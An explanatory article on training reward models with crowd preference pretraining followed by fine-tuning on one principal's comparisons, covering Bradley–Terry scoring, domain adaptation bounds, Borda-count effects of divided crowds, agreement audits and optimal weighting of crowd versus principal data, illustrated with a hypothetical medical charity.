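# Preference pretraining for reward models: when crowd preferences help or harm a model of one principal's values

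## Reward models, crowd preferences and the principal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score meant to reflect how much someone prefers that response. Developers use the score in place of human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chat assistants, a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers to the same question and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

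The "someone" in that definition is often a whole population. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *PerSPL* that most reward models pool all the available comparisons and learn a single notion of a good response for everyone. Some developers instead need the score to represent the values of one person, group or organisation, known as the principal. Crowd preferences are votes and comparisons pooled from people whom nobody chose to represent the principal. They run to many millions, while the principal's own comparisons are scarce. Developers can therefore train the reward model on crowd preferences first, a step called preference pretraining, and then continue training it (fine-tune it) on the principal's comparisons. This can save a great deal of labelling, but the resulting model can still score responses by the crowd's tastes.

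### How comparisons become scores

No one has written a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so reward models learn from pairs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. The developer takes a language model and adds a small linear layer that maps the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a fragment of one) to a single number. Training then adjusts both the model and the layer so that the response the person chose in each pair tends to score higher than the one they rejected.

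The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that the judge will pick the first response about 73 times in 100. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the judge in fact made:

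$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The loss is 0.31 if the judge picked the response with score 1.2, and 1.31 if the judge picked the other one. In the second case, the gradient on the gap between the scores is about 2.7 times as large and has the opposite sign. Comparisons that contradict the current scores therefore change the model more than those that agree with them, which matters when a few comparisons have to correct a model already trained on millions of votes.

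These formulas depend only on differences between scores. Xu and colleagues give the example of one prompt whose two responses score 101 and 100 and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The model makes the same prediction for both pairs, although the first pair's scores are 100 points higher. Raw scores therefore can't be used to compare responses to different prompts.

The formula also determines what a model learns from people who disagree. If 73% of voters prefer the first of two responses, the best-fitting gap between the responses' scores is 1, and if the voters split evenly, it is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates this with one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones. A pooled model gives both answers nearly the same score and satisfies neither user. With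 enough data, the crowd's split on a pair determines the gap, even when the principal is in the minority. More votes from the same crowd only make the result more precise.

### Three stages of training

A reward model with preference pretraining is trained on three sets of data in sequence. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described this sequence in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

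The first stage is language-model pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text without any preference data. Askell and colleagues used 400 billion tokens for this. Two years later, Alibaba used up to 3 trillion for its Qwen models, according to *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

Preference pretraining uses millions of pairs. Askell and colleagues built 5.8 million from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 1.1 million from Reddit comments and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that had reverted suspected vandalism. They scored each StackExchange answer by taking the base-2 logarithm of one plus its upvotes, rounding it, and adding a point if the asker had accepted the answer. They then paired answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. For example, an answer with seven upvotes scores 3 and is labelled better than an answer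 with one upvote, which scores 1. A pair can enter the data without any voter having compared its two answers side by side. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) later used the same approach in *WorldPM* for about 15 million StackExchange pairs.

Fine-tuning on the intended preferences uses much less data, typically thousands to tens of thousands of pairs according to Askell and colleagues. Later studies have used both smaller and larger datasets. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes fine-tuning on only 400 comparisons about hiring, while Wang and colleagues tried sets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000. In transfer learning, the data a model learns from first is called the source (here the crowd's preferences), and the data on which its performance matters is called the target (here the principal's).

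In the Qwen report, fine-tuning, the last stage of training, moved the reward model towards one set of judges and slightly away from another. After preference pretraining, the model picked the preferred response in 62.7% of one set of Alibaba's own test comparisons, and fine-tuning raised that to 74.8%. On a comparable set from Anthropic, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 74.0%.

Both earlier stages can leave preferences in the reward model. The evidence is direct for language-model pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on the language models Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google), using identical preference data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. In training on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap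 narrowed early and then stopped narrowing. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in these experiments, and a Qwen-based model still differed from the Llama and Gemma versions after that many.

Fine-tuning on a principal's 2,000 comparisons is unlikely to remove all the preferences a reward model has inherited from earlier training. But the figure of 100,000 applies only to preferences inherited from language-model pretraining, because the two reward models were trained on the same preference data and differed only in the pretraining before it. It does not measure how long preferences learned from forum votes during preference pretraining last. Much of the research on inherited preferences varies only one of these two earlier stages, so its numbers do not apply to the other.

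### Who the principal is, and why its comparisons are few

The principal may be a single user, and individuals supply very little data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large collection effort in which 3,603 paid annotators in five countries judged responses by their own opinions, and the median annotator contributed 67 comparisons. Experiments on personal reward models use a similar amount of data per user, or less. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, Xu and colleagues had 25 labelled pairs for each user in training and 12 for each new user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allowed 100 or 150 pairs for each user in training and 50 for each new user.

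A profession can produce more labels than one person can, since its members can share the work. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each with two judgements from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. MultiPref took a lot of work to build, and it covers many fields.

Companies often have a written policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Someone who understands the policy can apply it to any number of response pairs, but they still have to judge each pair, and the hard cases are those where the text leaves room for argument. Lambert points out that outsiders do not know how the Model Spec translates into the data OpenAI collects.

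The shortage comes from limited time and money. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators and found that a bare choice took just under a minute, and a choice with recorded reasons about six. At that rate, 2,000 comparisons take about 31 hours, or about 190 with reasons. Crowdworkers can easily put in those hours, but senior clinicians or a company's policy lead mostly cannot, and technical answers probably take longer to check. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with outside labellers for preference data costs about $500,000, and that a good part of the early batches will probably be discarded. He says many new teams skip human data altogether and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model. A team that fine-tunes a ready-made reward model has, in effect, accepted another developer's choice of crowd.

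*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of public reward models whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. That is 13,000 times as many as a principal with 2,000 comparisons can offer.

### A medical charity and a forum

A hypothetical medical charity runs an online advice service and wants a reward model to help it choose among drafted answers. It firmly prefers answers that are short, because many readers are ill or worried, and that state uncertainty plainly where the evidence is weak. Its clinical staff have found time for 2,000 comparisons. The charity plans to fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained on forum votes, which favour long, confident answers.

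A reader asks whether vitamin D will help with tiredness. One draft says in two sentences that it may help people with a deficiency, which a blood test can detect, and that the evidence for anyone else is weak. The other is six paragraphs long, recommends a daily dose and promises more energy within weeks. After preference pretraining, the model scores the long draft 1.2 and the short one 0.2, so it predicts a 73% chance that a judge will prefer the long draft. The charity would choose the short one. A contested comparison is a pair like this, which the principal and the crowd majority would rank in opposite orders.

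There is direct evidence that real crowds tend to prefer longer answers. Wang and colleagues found that StackExchange votes correlate with answer length, and that their model learned this correlation early. At the start of training, it was right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The second figure rose steadily with more data. Other crowds also favor longer answers, though only modestly. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier findings that the longer response wins 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets.

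The evidence on confidence is less direct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models by putting a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. Hedging the correct answer in this way reduced the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a flatly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged wrong answer. These models learned mostly from curated preference data rather than raw forum votes, so the result makes the charity's worry plausible without confirming it for any given forum. The direction of a bias also can't be assumed. In the same experiments, an older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised them.

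### Covariate shift and preference shift

The forum differs from the charity in two ways that call for different remedies.

The forum's questions are largely about programming, mathematics and hobbies, and people wrote the answers. The charity's questions come from patients, and a language model drafts the answers. This is covariate shift, where the prompts and responses that occur differ but the preferences over them stay the same. It would be the only problem if forum voters, shown the charity's pairs, chose as the charity does. In that case, the crowd's data would contain few examples relevant to the charity, but the labels would match the charity's preferences. More crowd data, or a selection closer to health questions, should then help.

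The vitamin D pair is a case of preference shift, because the voters and the charity choose differently between the same two drafts. Collecting more votes does not help, because the reward gap between the drafts then converges to the value that matches the crowd's majority, which prefers the draft the charity rejects. In symbols, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of $(x, y_1, y_2)$, and preference shift is a change in $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, y_1, y_2)$.

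A true disagreement between the crowd and the principal is easy to confuse with a shortcut the model has learned. On a programming forum, a longer answer often deserves its votes because it includes working code and covers the awkward cases. A model trained there may learn that longer is better and apply this to health questions, where the extra paragraphs are padding. To the charity, the model would seem to have learned the wrong preferences, even if every forum voter would have agreed with the charity about the health answers. Wang and colleagues found evidence of such a shortcut. Their model's predictions tracked length more closely than the votes did, and the excess shrank with more data and larger models. So part of the crowd's apparent preference for length comes from the model exaggerating it, and better training may reduce that part. Only judgements from both groups on the same pairs,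 as in MultiPref, can separate a true disagreement from a shortcut.

The charity can skip the forum votes and train only on its own 2,000 comparisons, but the model then has to learn relevance, accuracy and clarity from them as well as brevity and candour. Or it can start from a model pretrained on the votes, which has already learned much of what everyone agrees on, and use some of the 2,000 to undo the preferences the charity rejects. Experiments have found the largest gains from preference pretraining when the fine-tuning set is small, which favours the second option. The risk is negative transfer, where the model ends up worse on the principal's comparisons than it would have been without the crowd data. Whether a principal with a few hundred or a few thousand comparisons should start from the crowd depends on how many of the comparisons it cares about are contested, and on how many of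 its own it needs to reverse the crowd's preferences on those.

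## Working out how the crowd differs from the principal

Before training, a developer can measure part of the difference between the forum and the charity using only the text of their comparisons. The other part depends on what the charity would choose, which only the charity can supply. Domain adaptation theory, which studies models that learn from one kind of data and make predictions on another, separates these two parts. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves the theory's standard results, two upper limits on target error, which is the model's error on the second kind of data.

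The theory covers yes-or-no predictions, so a reward model has to be recast as one. Let an input $x$ be a prompt with two responses, and let $h(x)=1$ if the model scores the first response higher and 0 otherwise. Write $f_S(x)$ for the share of the crowd that prefers the first response and $f_T(x)$ for the principal's preference, usually 0 or 1. The inputs come from a distribution $D_S$ for the crowd and $D_T$ for the principal. The source error is then

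$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_S}\,|h(x) - f_S(x)|,$$

the rate at which the model contradicts a randomly chosen crowd vote. The target error $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the same thing for the principal. If 73% of voters prefer a draft, a model that ranks it first still has an error of 0.27 on that pair. Only the winner counts here, so the theory ignores how far apart the scores are.

### Two limits on the target error

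Theorem 1 holds for any model $h$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\big\}.$$

The first term is the model's error in predicting the crowd's choices. The second is covariate shift, the divergence between the crowd's and the principal's distributions of prompts and responses. It equals twice the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same group of inputs. The last term is preference shift, the rate at which the crowd and the principal choose differently on the same pairs. This term uses whichever distribution gives the lower rate.

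If 2% of the forum's comparisons and 90% of the charity's concern medication, $d_1$ is at least 1.76. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem's bound then rules nothing out. It is also impossible to estimate $d_1$ reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. Much of the difference it measures may be irrelevant too, because two sets of text can differ in ways that wouldn't affect any reward model's scores.

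Theorem 2 therefore counts only differences that could matter to the models under consideration. Let $H$ be the set of models that training could produce. For any two of them, look at the inputs on which they disagree, and compare how common those inputs are in each distribution. Twice the largest gap, over all pairs of models, is the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$. The theorem also replaces the labelling term with $\lambda$, the combined error of the best single model for both sets:

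$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)].$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in $H$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

Here $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is the divergence measured on $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each set. The square-root term allows for sampling error, and $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, a measure of how complicated a pattern its models can fit.

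The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$, and write $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$ for the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree with each other on the principal's inputs. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\varepsilon_T(h) &\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*)\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}\\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}\\
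&= \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because whenever $h$ contradicts the charity on a pair, either $h^*$ contradicts the charity too or $h$ and $h^*$ differ. The second line moves from the charity's inputs to the forum's, which by the definition of the divergence changes the rate at which two models disagree by at most half the divergence. The third line holds because if $h$ and $h^*$ differ on a pair, at least one of them contradicts the voter. Replacing the true divergence with its estimate adds the square root term. The second line uses no labels, and everything in the bound that depends on the charity's preferences is in $\lambda$.

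### Measuring the divergence with a classifier

Because the divergence involves only inputs, a developer can estimate it without asking the charity anything. The method is to mix unlabelled comparisons from the two sets and train a classifier to tell which set each one came from. If the classifier misplaces a share $e_S$ of the forum's comparisons and $e_T$ of the charity's, the estimate is

$$\hat d = 2\,(1 - e_S - e_T).$$

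A classifier that does no better than chance gives 0, and a perfect one gives 2. A classifier that is right 90% of the time on each set gives 1.6, which would add 0.8 to the bound.

Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues tested this measure in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, using Amazon product reviews that had to be classified as positive or negative. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable), the distance from clothing reviews was 0.34 for kitchen reviews, 0.45 for electronics, 0.72 for DVDs and 0.78 for books. Models trained on the more distant products made more errors on clothing. The measure can therefore help a developer choose between crowds, as long as their voters want roughly what the principal wants. The reviews met the equivalent condition because praise means much the same thing for any product, and the researchers treated $\lambda$ as negligible, but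 a developer doing preference pretraining can't assume that the condition holds.

The estimate has two further weaknesses. First, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, the classifier gives a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound, which is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. Second, the estimate can be high because of differences that hardly matter. For example, a classifier could tell the forum's answers from the charity's machine-drafted ones by punctuation alone. Training a second classifier on only the prompts would show how much of the separation comes from them.

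Even a real difference in inputs may do little harm. *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives an example in which the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and the target inputs from 0 to 1, with the same labels on both. The divergence adds 0.5 to the bound on target error, however much source data there is. But half of the source data is spread over the same interval as the target data, so the target error is at most twice the source error. Likewise, if half of the forum's comparisons looked just like the charity's, and the two agreed on them, a model wrong on 1% of the forum's comparisons would be wrong on at most 2% of the charity's.

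### Why some of the principal's labels are indispensable

Suppose the forum and the charity judged the same pairs of drafts, and the forum always chose the longer draft while the charity always chose the shorter. The inputs are identical, so the classifier can only guess which of the two a pair came from, and the divergence is zero. But every model contradicts either the forum or the charity on each pair, so $\lambda$ is 1, and a model that has learned the forum's preferences perfectly is wrong about the charity's every time.

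Using the unlabelled text more cleverly would not help. A second charity could have the same questions and drafts but staff who agree with the forum. Any procedure that uses only the inputs and the forum's votes must return the same answer for both charities, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Feng and Tian present a general version of this result. For any learning method that has no target labels, there are cases with arbitrarily small divergence in which the method has at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half of the target inputs. Methods that make source and target features indistinguishable reduce the divergence but don't remove this obstacle.

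Estimating $\lambda$ itself is awkward. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough target labels to do it accurately would not need the source data in the first place. It can also mislead. A large reward model might recognise forum answers by their style, then apply the forum's preferences to them and the charity's preferences to the charity's drafts. That single model does well on both sets, so $\lambda$ is close to zero, even though the forum and the charity would disagree about the same pair. (The divergence is then large, because $H$ contains models that treat the two sets differently.)

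The labelling term in Theorem 1 is a better target. It measures how often the crowd and the principal differ on the same pairs, and a few hundred labels are enough to estimate one proportion, though far too few to train a reward model. If the charity labels a random sample of forum comparisons, and would always label a given pair the same way, the rate at which its labels disagree with a randomly chosen forum vote on the same pair is an unbiased estimate of $\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|$.

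### What an upper bound does not prove

Both theorems give upper bounds on error, so a high value is not evidence that the crowd data will do harm. A bound of 0.9 is compatible with an error of 0.1. In practice the bound is usually too high to be informative. The review classifiers of Ben-David and colleagues had a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each set and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, and a modern reward model is far more complex than a linear classifier. The researchers say they had much too little data for meaningful numbers, and they used the theory to predict which sources would do better than others.

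Theorem 2 also cannot predict negative transfer, because it does not compare the model with the target-only baseline, the same model trained without the crowd data. It describes a model trained on the source and then applied unchanged, whereas preference pretraining is followed by training on the principal's data. (Ben-David and colleagues have another theorem on how to weight source and target data when training on both.) This further training matters a great deal when the crowd's preferences are the opposite of the principal's. Blitzer and colleagues observe that source data with exactly reversed labels still carries information about the target. A developer who learned from a handful of the charity's comparisons that the forum's preferences were backwards could change the sign of every score and have a perfect model, despite a $\lambda$ of 1. Real disagreements are rarely that regular,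 but a consistent one, such as a taste for length, should be easier to correct than one that varies from question to question.

### What a model learns when the crowd disagrees with itself

Pooled votes usually come without a record of who cast them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the voter's identity or the instructions the voter was following. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. For a response $a$ among a set $A$ of possible responses, the count is

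$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b),$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$, and a response compared with itself counts as one half. It is the average rate at which $a$ wins.

The reason lies in the loss function. At its minimum, without regularisation, the wins that the model predicts for each response add up to the wins that the response really has:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

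A response with more total wins therefore needs a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

The response with more votes always gets the higher score when there are only two responses, but not always when there are three. The following example applies the numbers from one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' proofs to the charity. A crowd votes on a short, a medium and a long draft, and 60% of voters prefer them in that order. Another 10% rank them in the reverse order. The remaining 30% put the medium draft first, and the example has two cases, which differ only in whether these voters rank the short draft second or last.

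| | 30% rank the short draft last | 30% rank the short draft second |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer short to medium | 60% | 60% |
| Borda count, short | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Borda count, medium | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Borda count, long | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Draft with the highest score | medium | short |

In both cases, 60% of voters prefer the short draft to the medium one. In the first case, however, a minority ranks the short draft last, and the pooled model ranks the medium draft first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to this case gives scores of about 1.03 for the short draft, 1.17 for the medium and 0 for the long. The model therefore predicts that 46% of voters, rather than 60%, will prefer short to medium.

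The charity also prefers the short draft, so the pair is not contested by majority vote, but a model pretrained on this crowd still gets it wrong. The outcome also depends on which drafts the developer compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) extends the theorem to responses that appear with unequal frequency, where each win counts in proportion to how common the opponent is. In the first case above, the medium draft comes out ahead only if the long draft makes up more than a quarter of the responses. Adding near-copies of the long draft can therefore change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this weakness of Borda counts as a clone effect.

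"Dislikes enough" refers here to position in the ranking. The data don't record how much a voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The model learns to leave this information out, even though it would matter greatly to the low-income students and barely inconvenience the rest. They also proved that no method can reliably recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

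*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, the pooled model preserves the crowd's order on any pair where the whole crowd agrees. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then $a$ beats every other response at least as often as $b$ does, so its Borda count is higher. This is the best theoretical argument for preference pretraining, provided the principal agrees with the crowd on those pairs.

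Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect in language models by training reward models on Anthropic's comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 4%, and the one trained on both in 25%. For this test, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, because the two kinds of label originally came with different kinds of prompt, so the prompt indicated which criterion applied. A crowd whose subgroups ask different questions may therefore do less damage than the theorem suggests.

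The same researchers offer a way to detect a divided crowd without knowing who voted. Their model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score, and $r^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For one version of the model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. A low value is a sign that the crowd is split, but it doesn't show which side the charity would be on.

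### Auditing agreement

A developer can begin by finding out what the crowd rewards, which again needs no labels from the principal. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, and checked how often people had chosen that response. Their measure of strength, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplies the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the two responses differed in that trait. On general Chatbot Arena data, it was 0.16 for longer answers, 0.10 for more confident ones, −0.09 for more concise ones and −0.05 for those that acknowledged more uncertainty. All four results run against the charity's policy, but they are small and only correlations.

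Expertise is a poor guide to where a principal will differ from the crowd. In the MultiPref data, the preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.37 among ordinary crowdworkers and still 0.30 to 0.32 among people with graduate degrees. To find out where the charity differs, its staff have to label a sample of the forum's comparisons.

They should see the two responses in random order, without the votes, and apply the charity's policy. Crowds are often given the opposite instruction. Annotators for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, for example, were told in their guidelines to ignore what the company might value. A second member of staff should label some of the same pairs, because if two clinicians agree only 80% of the time, 75% agreement with the forum is nearly as good as could be expected.

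A simple random sample gives an honest overall rate. At just under a minute per choice, 400 comparisons take six or seven hours. The results might look like this hypothetical set, with 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula for proportions:

| Forum comparisons | Number | Charity agrees | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 75% | 71–79% |
| Forum chose a much longer response | 100 | 45% | 36–55% |
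| All others | 300 | 85% | 81–89% |
| Health questions | 40 | 50% | 35–65% |

Agreement differs sharply by length, which the overall figure doesn't show. Health questions are most of what the charity cares about, but with 40 labels it can't tell whether it usually agrees or disagrees with the forum on them. Estimating the agreement rate to within about five points either way would take some 385 labels, so it makes sense to add an extra batch of health comparisons and report it separately. The classifier that separates forum comparisons from the charity's can help select this batch, since the forum comparisons it mistakes for the charity's are the most relevant. Paying crowdworkers to judge a few hundred of the charity's own pairs is also worthwhile, because agreement on forum answers may not carry over to drafts by a language model.

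Breaking the results down by topic and trait together is more informative, but it creates more chances for a false alarm. Ten topics and four traits give 40 intervals, and on average two of them will miss the true value. Findeis and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which similarly crosses topics with traits, keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. That filter is weak by itself, because pure noise passes it half the time. A charity with few labels should choose three or four traits in advance from its own policy and check any surprising result on fresh comparisons.

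The last step is to list the contested comparisons, leaving out disagreements that come from chance or error. If 73% of voters side with the charity on a pair, a single recorded vote will contradict it 27% of the time, so the charity should use pairs with many votes or collect more votes on the disputed pairs. A second member of staff should then check each remaining disagreement for mistakes. This check should come after the agreement rates are calculated, because correcting only the disagreements would inflate the rates. Each entry should record the prompt, both responses, the split of votes, and the topic and traits involved. The charity should also make a separate list of pairs like the short and medium drafts above, on which it agrees with the majority but a model trained on the crowd does not.

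## Deciding how much weight the crowd should get

A few hundred comparisons give a noisy estimate of what the charity wants. Adding millions of forum votes reduces the noise but shifts the estimate towards the voters' slightly different preferences. A crowd that disagrees with the principal can still improve the model, as long as the disagreement adds less error than the votes remove. For a single trait, a few lines of algebra show how much weight to give the crowd.

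### The break-even point for one trait

When two drafts differ only in length, the charity's staff choose the shorter one with some probability $p$. The log-odds of that choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, are on the same scale as a difference between Bradley–Terry scores. If the charity estimates the log-odds from $n$ such comparisons, the variance of the estimate is about $1/(np(1-p))$, or about $4/n$ when $p$ is near one half.

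Suppose the forum's log-odds differ from the charity's by $\delta$. A very large sample of votes has almost no sampling error, so using the forum's figure in place of the charity's gives a squared error of $\delta^2$. The two errors are equal when

$$n = \frac{4}{\delta^2}.$$

Near even odds, $\delta = 0.2$ is the difference between 50% and 55%, and the break-even point is 100 comparisons. At $\delta = 0.5$, the difference between 50% and 62%, the break-even point is 16. If 73% of voters prefer the long draft and the charity's staff choose the short one 73% of the time, $\delta$ is 2, and the votes are worth little more than a single comparison.

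The charity doesn't have to choose between the two estimates. If it gives its own a weight of $\alpha$ and the forum's $1-\alpha$, the expected squared error is

$$E(\alpha) = \alpha^2\,\frac{4}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\delta^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error at that weight:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4/n}, \qquad E(\alpha^*) = \frac{4}{n + 4/\delta^2}.$$

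This is the error the charity would get from $n + 4/\delta^2$ comparisons of its own, so even an unlimited supply of votes is worth only $4/\delta^2$ extra comparisons. In *Data enriched linear regression*, Chen, Owen and Shi (2013) showed more generally that the gain is at most $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one observation from the small sample. *ABC-Align* (2026) similarly notes that labels from language models have a persistent bias, which more labels do not average away.

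The votes are worth a fixed number of comparisons, so they help most when the principal has few of its own. With $\delta = 0.2$, they are worth 100 comparisons, which doubles the value of a set of 100 but adds only 5% to a set of 2,000. However, the charity's 2,000 comparisons cover many traits and topics, and perhaps only 50 show how it wants to word uncertainty about drug interactions. Chen and colleagues, working on consumer panels at Google, also saw the most meaningful improvements in data on specific groups of consumers.

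These gains depend on choosing $\alpha$. A developer who simply mixes the two datasets gives every comparison the same weight, so with $N$ votes $\alpha$ is $n/(n+N)$ and the error is

$$\left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2\delta^2 + \frac{4}{n+N}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.5$, adding nine votes lowers the error slightly, from 0.040 to 0.038. With 20 or more, the mixture is worse than the charity's data alone, and with 1,000 the error is 0.21. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, trained small neural networks to classify film reviews and found that adding more outside data without weighting it could also increase the error. At the best weight, the error kept falling.

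The same fall and rise occurs in image classifiers. In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell birds from cats and added rotated bird and cat images to the training set. Slightly rotated images always helped. When the images were rotated by 60° or 135°, adding a few helped, but adding 20 for every ordinary image did harm.

### The cost of misjudging the gap

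The best weight depends on $\delta$, which the charity doesn't know. The table gives the squared error for $n = 100$ and an unlimited number of votes.

| Estimate | $\delta = 0.2$ | $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Charity's comparisons alone | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Forum votes alone | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Even mixture | 0.02 | 0.0725 |
| Best mixture | 0.02 | 0.0345 |

A charity that believes the gap $\delta$ is 0.2 will weight the crowd's votes and its own data equally, expecting to halve its error. If $\delta$ is really 0.5, the error rises to 0.0725, which is 81% higher than with no votes. Even if the charity had known the true gap, its lowest possible error would have been 0.0345, with 86% of the weight on its own data.

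Overestimating the gap does much less harm. If the charity assumes 0.5 and the truth is 0.2, its error is about 0.030, still below the 0.04 it would get from its own data alone. In this model, overestimating the gap never makes the mixture worse than the charity's data alone, because the error rises steadily from its minimum at $\alpha^*$ to $4/n$ at $\alpha = 1$. A developer who is unsure of the gap should therefore give more weight to the principal's data.

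The charity has to estimate $\delta$ from the same scarce comparisons, so measuring it doesn't solve the problem. With 100 comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of 0.2. If the true value is 0.2, the estimate will fall between about −0.2 and 0.6 in 95% of samples, a range that includes both perfect agreement and a gap at which the even mixture does harm.

For a single trait, no rule for choosing $\alpha$ from the data beats using the small sample alone at every value of $\delta$. Chen and colleagues compared several rules in simulations with 100 observations in the small sample and 1,000 in the large one. Pooling the two samples unless they differ significantly, which many analysts would try first, had the highest maximum error. Inserting the estimated gap into the formula for $\alpha^*$ had the lowest.

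Choosing the weight from the data works better when there are several quantities to estimate. For linear regression with five or more coefficients, Chen and colleagues proved that a weight chosen this way can give a lower expected error than the small sample alone, however large the bias. The proof requires normally distributed errors and a small sample with at least ten more observations than coefficients. In a simulation with ten coefficients and no bias, the small sample alone gave 3.2 times the error of the ideal weighting, while one of their methods came within 15% of the ideal. When the bias was large, their methods performed about the same as the small sample alone.

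This result is related to Stein's paradox, the discovery that shrinking several estimates towards an arbitrary point can reduce their total error. The total can fall even if the estimate for brevity gets worse, as long as the others improve by more. This matters to the charity because brevity is one of the two things it cares about most.

### A bound for weighted training

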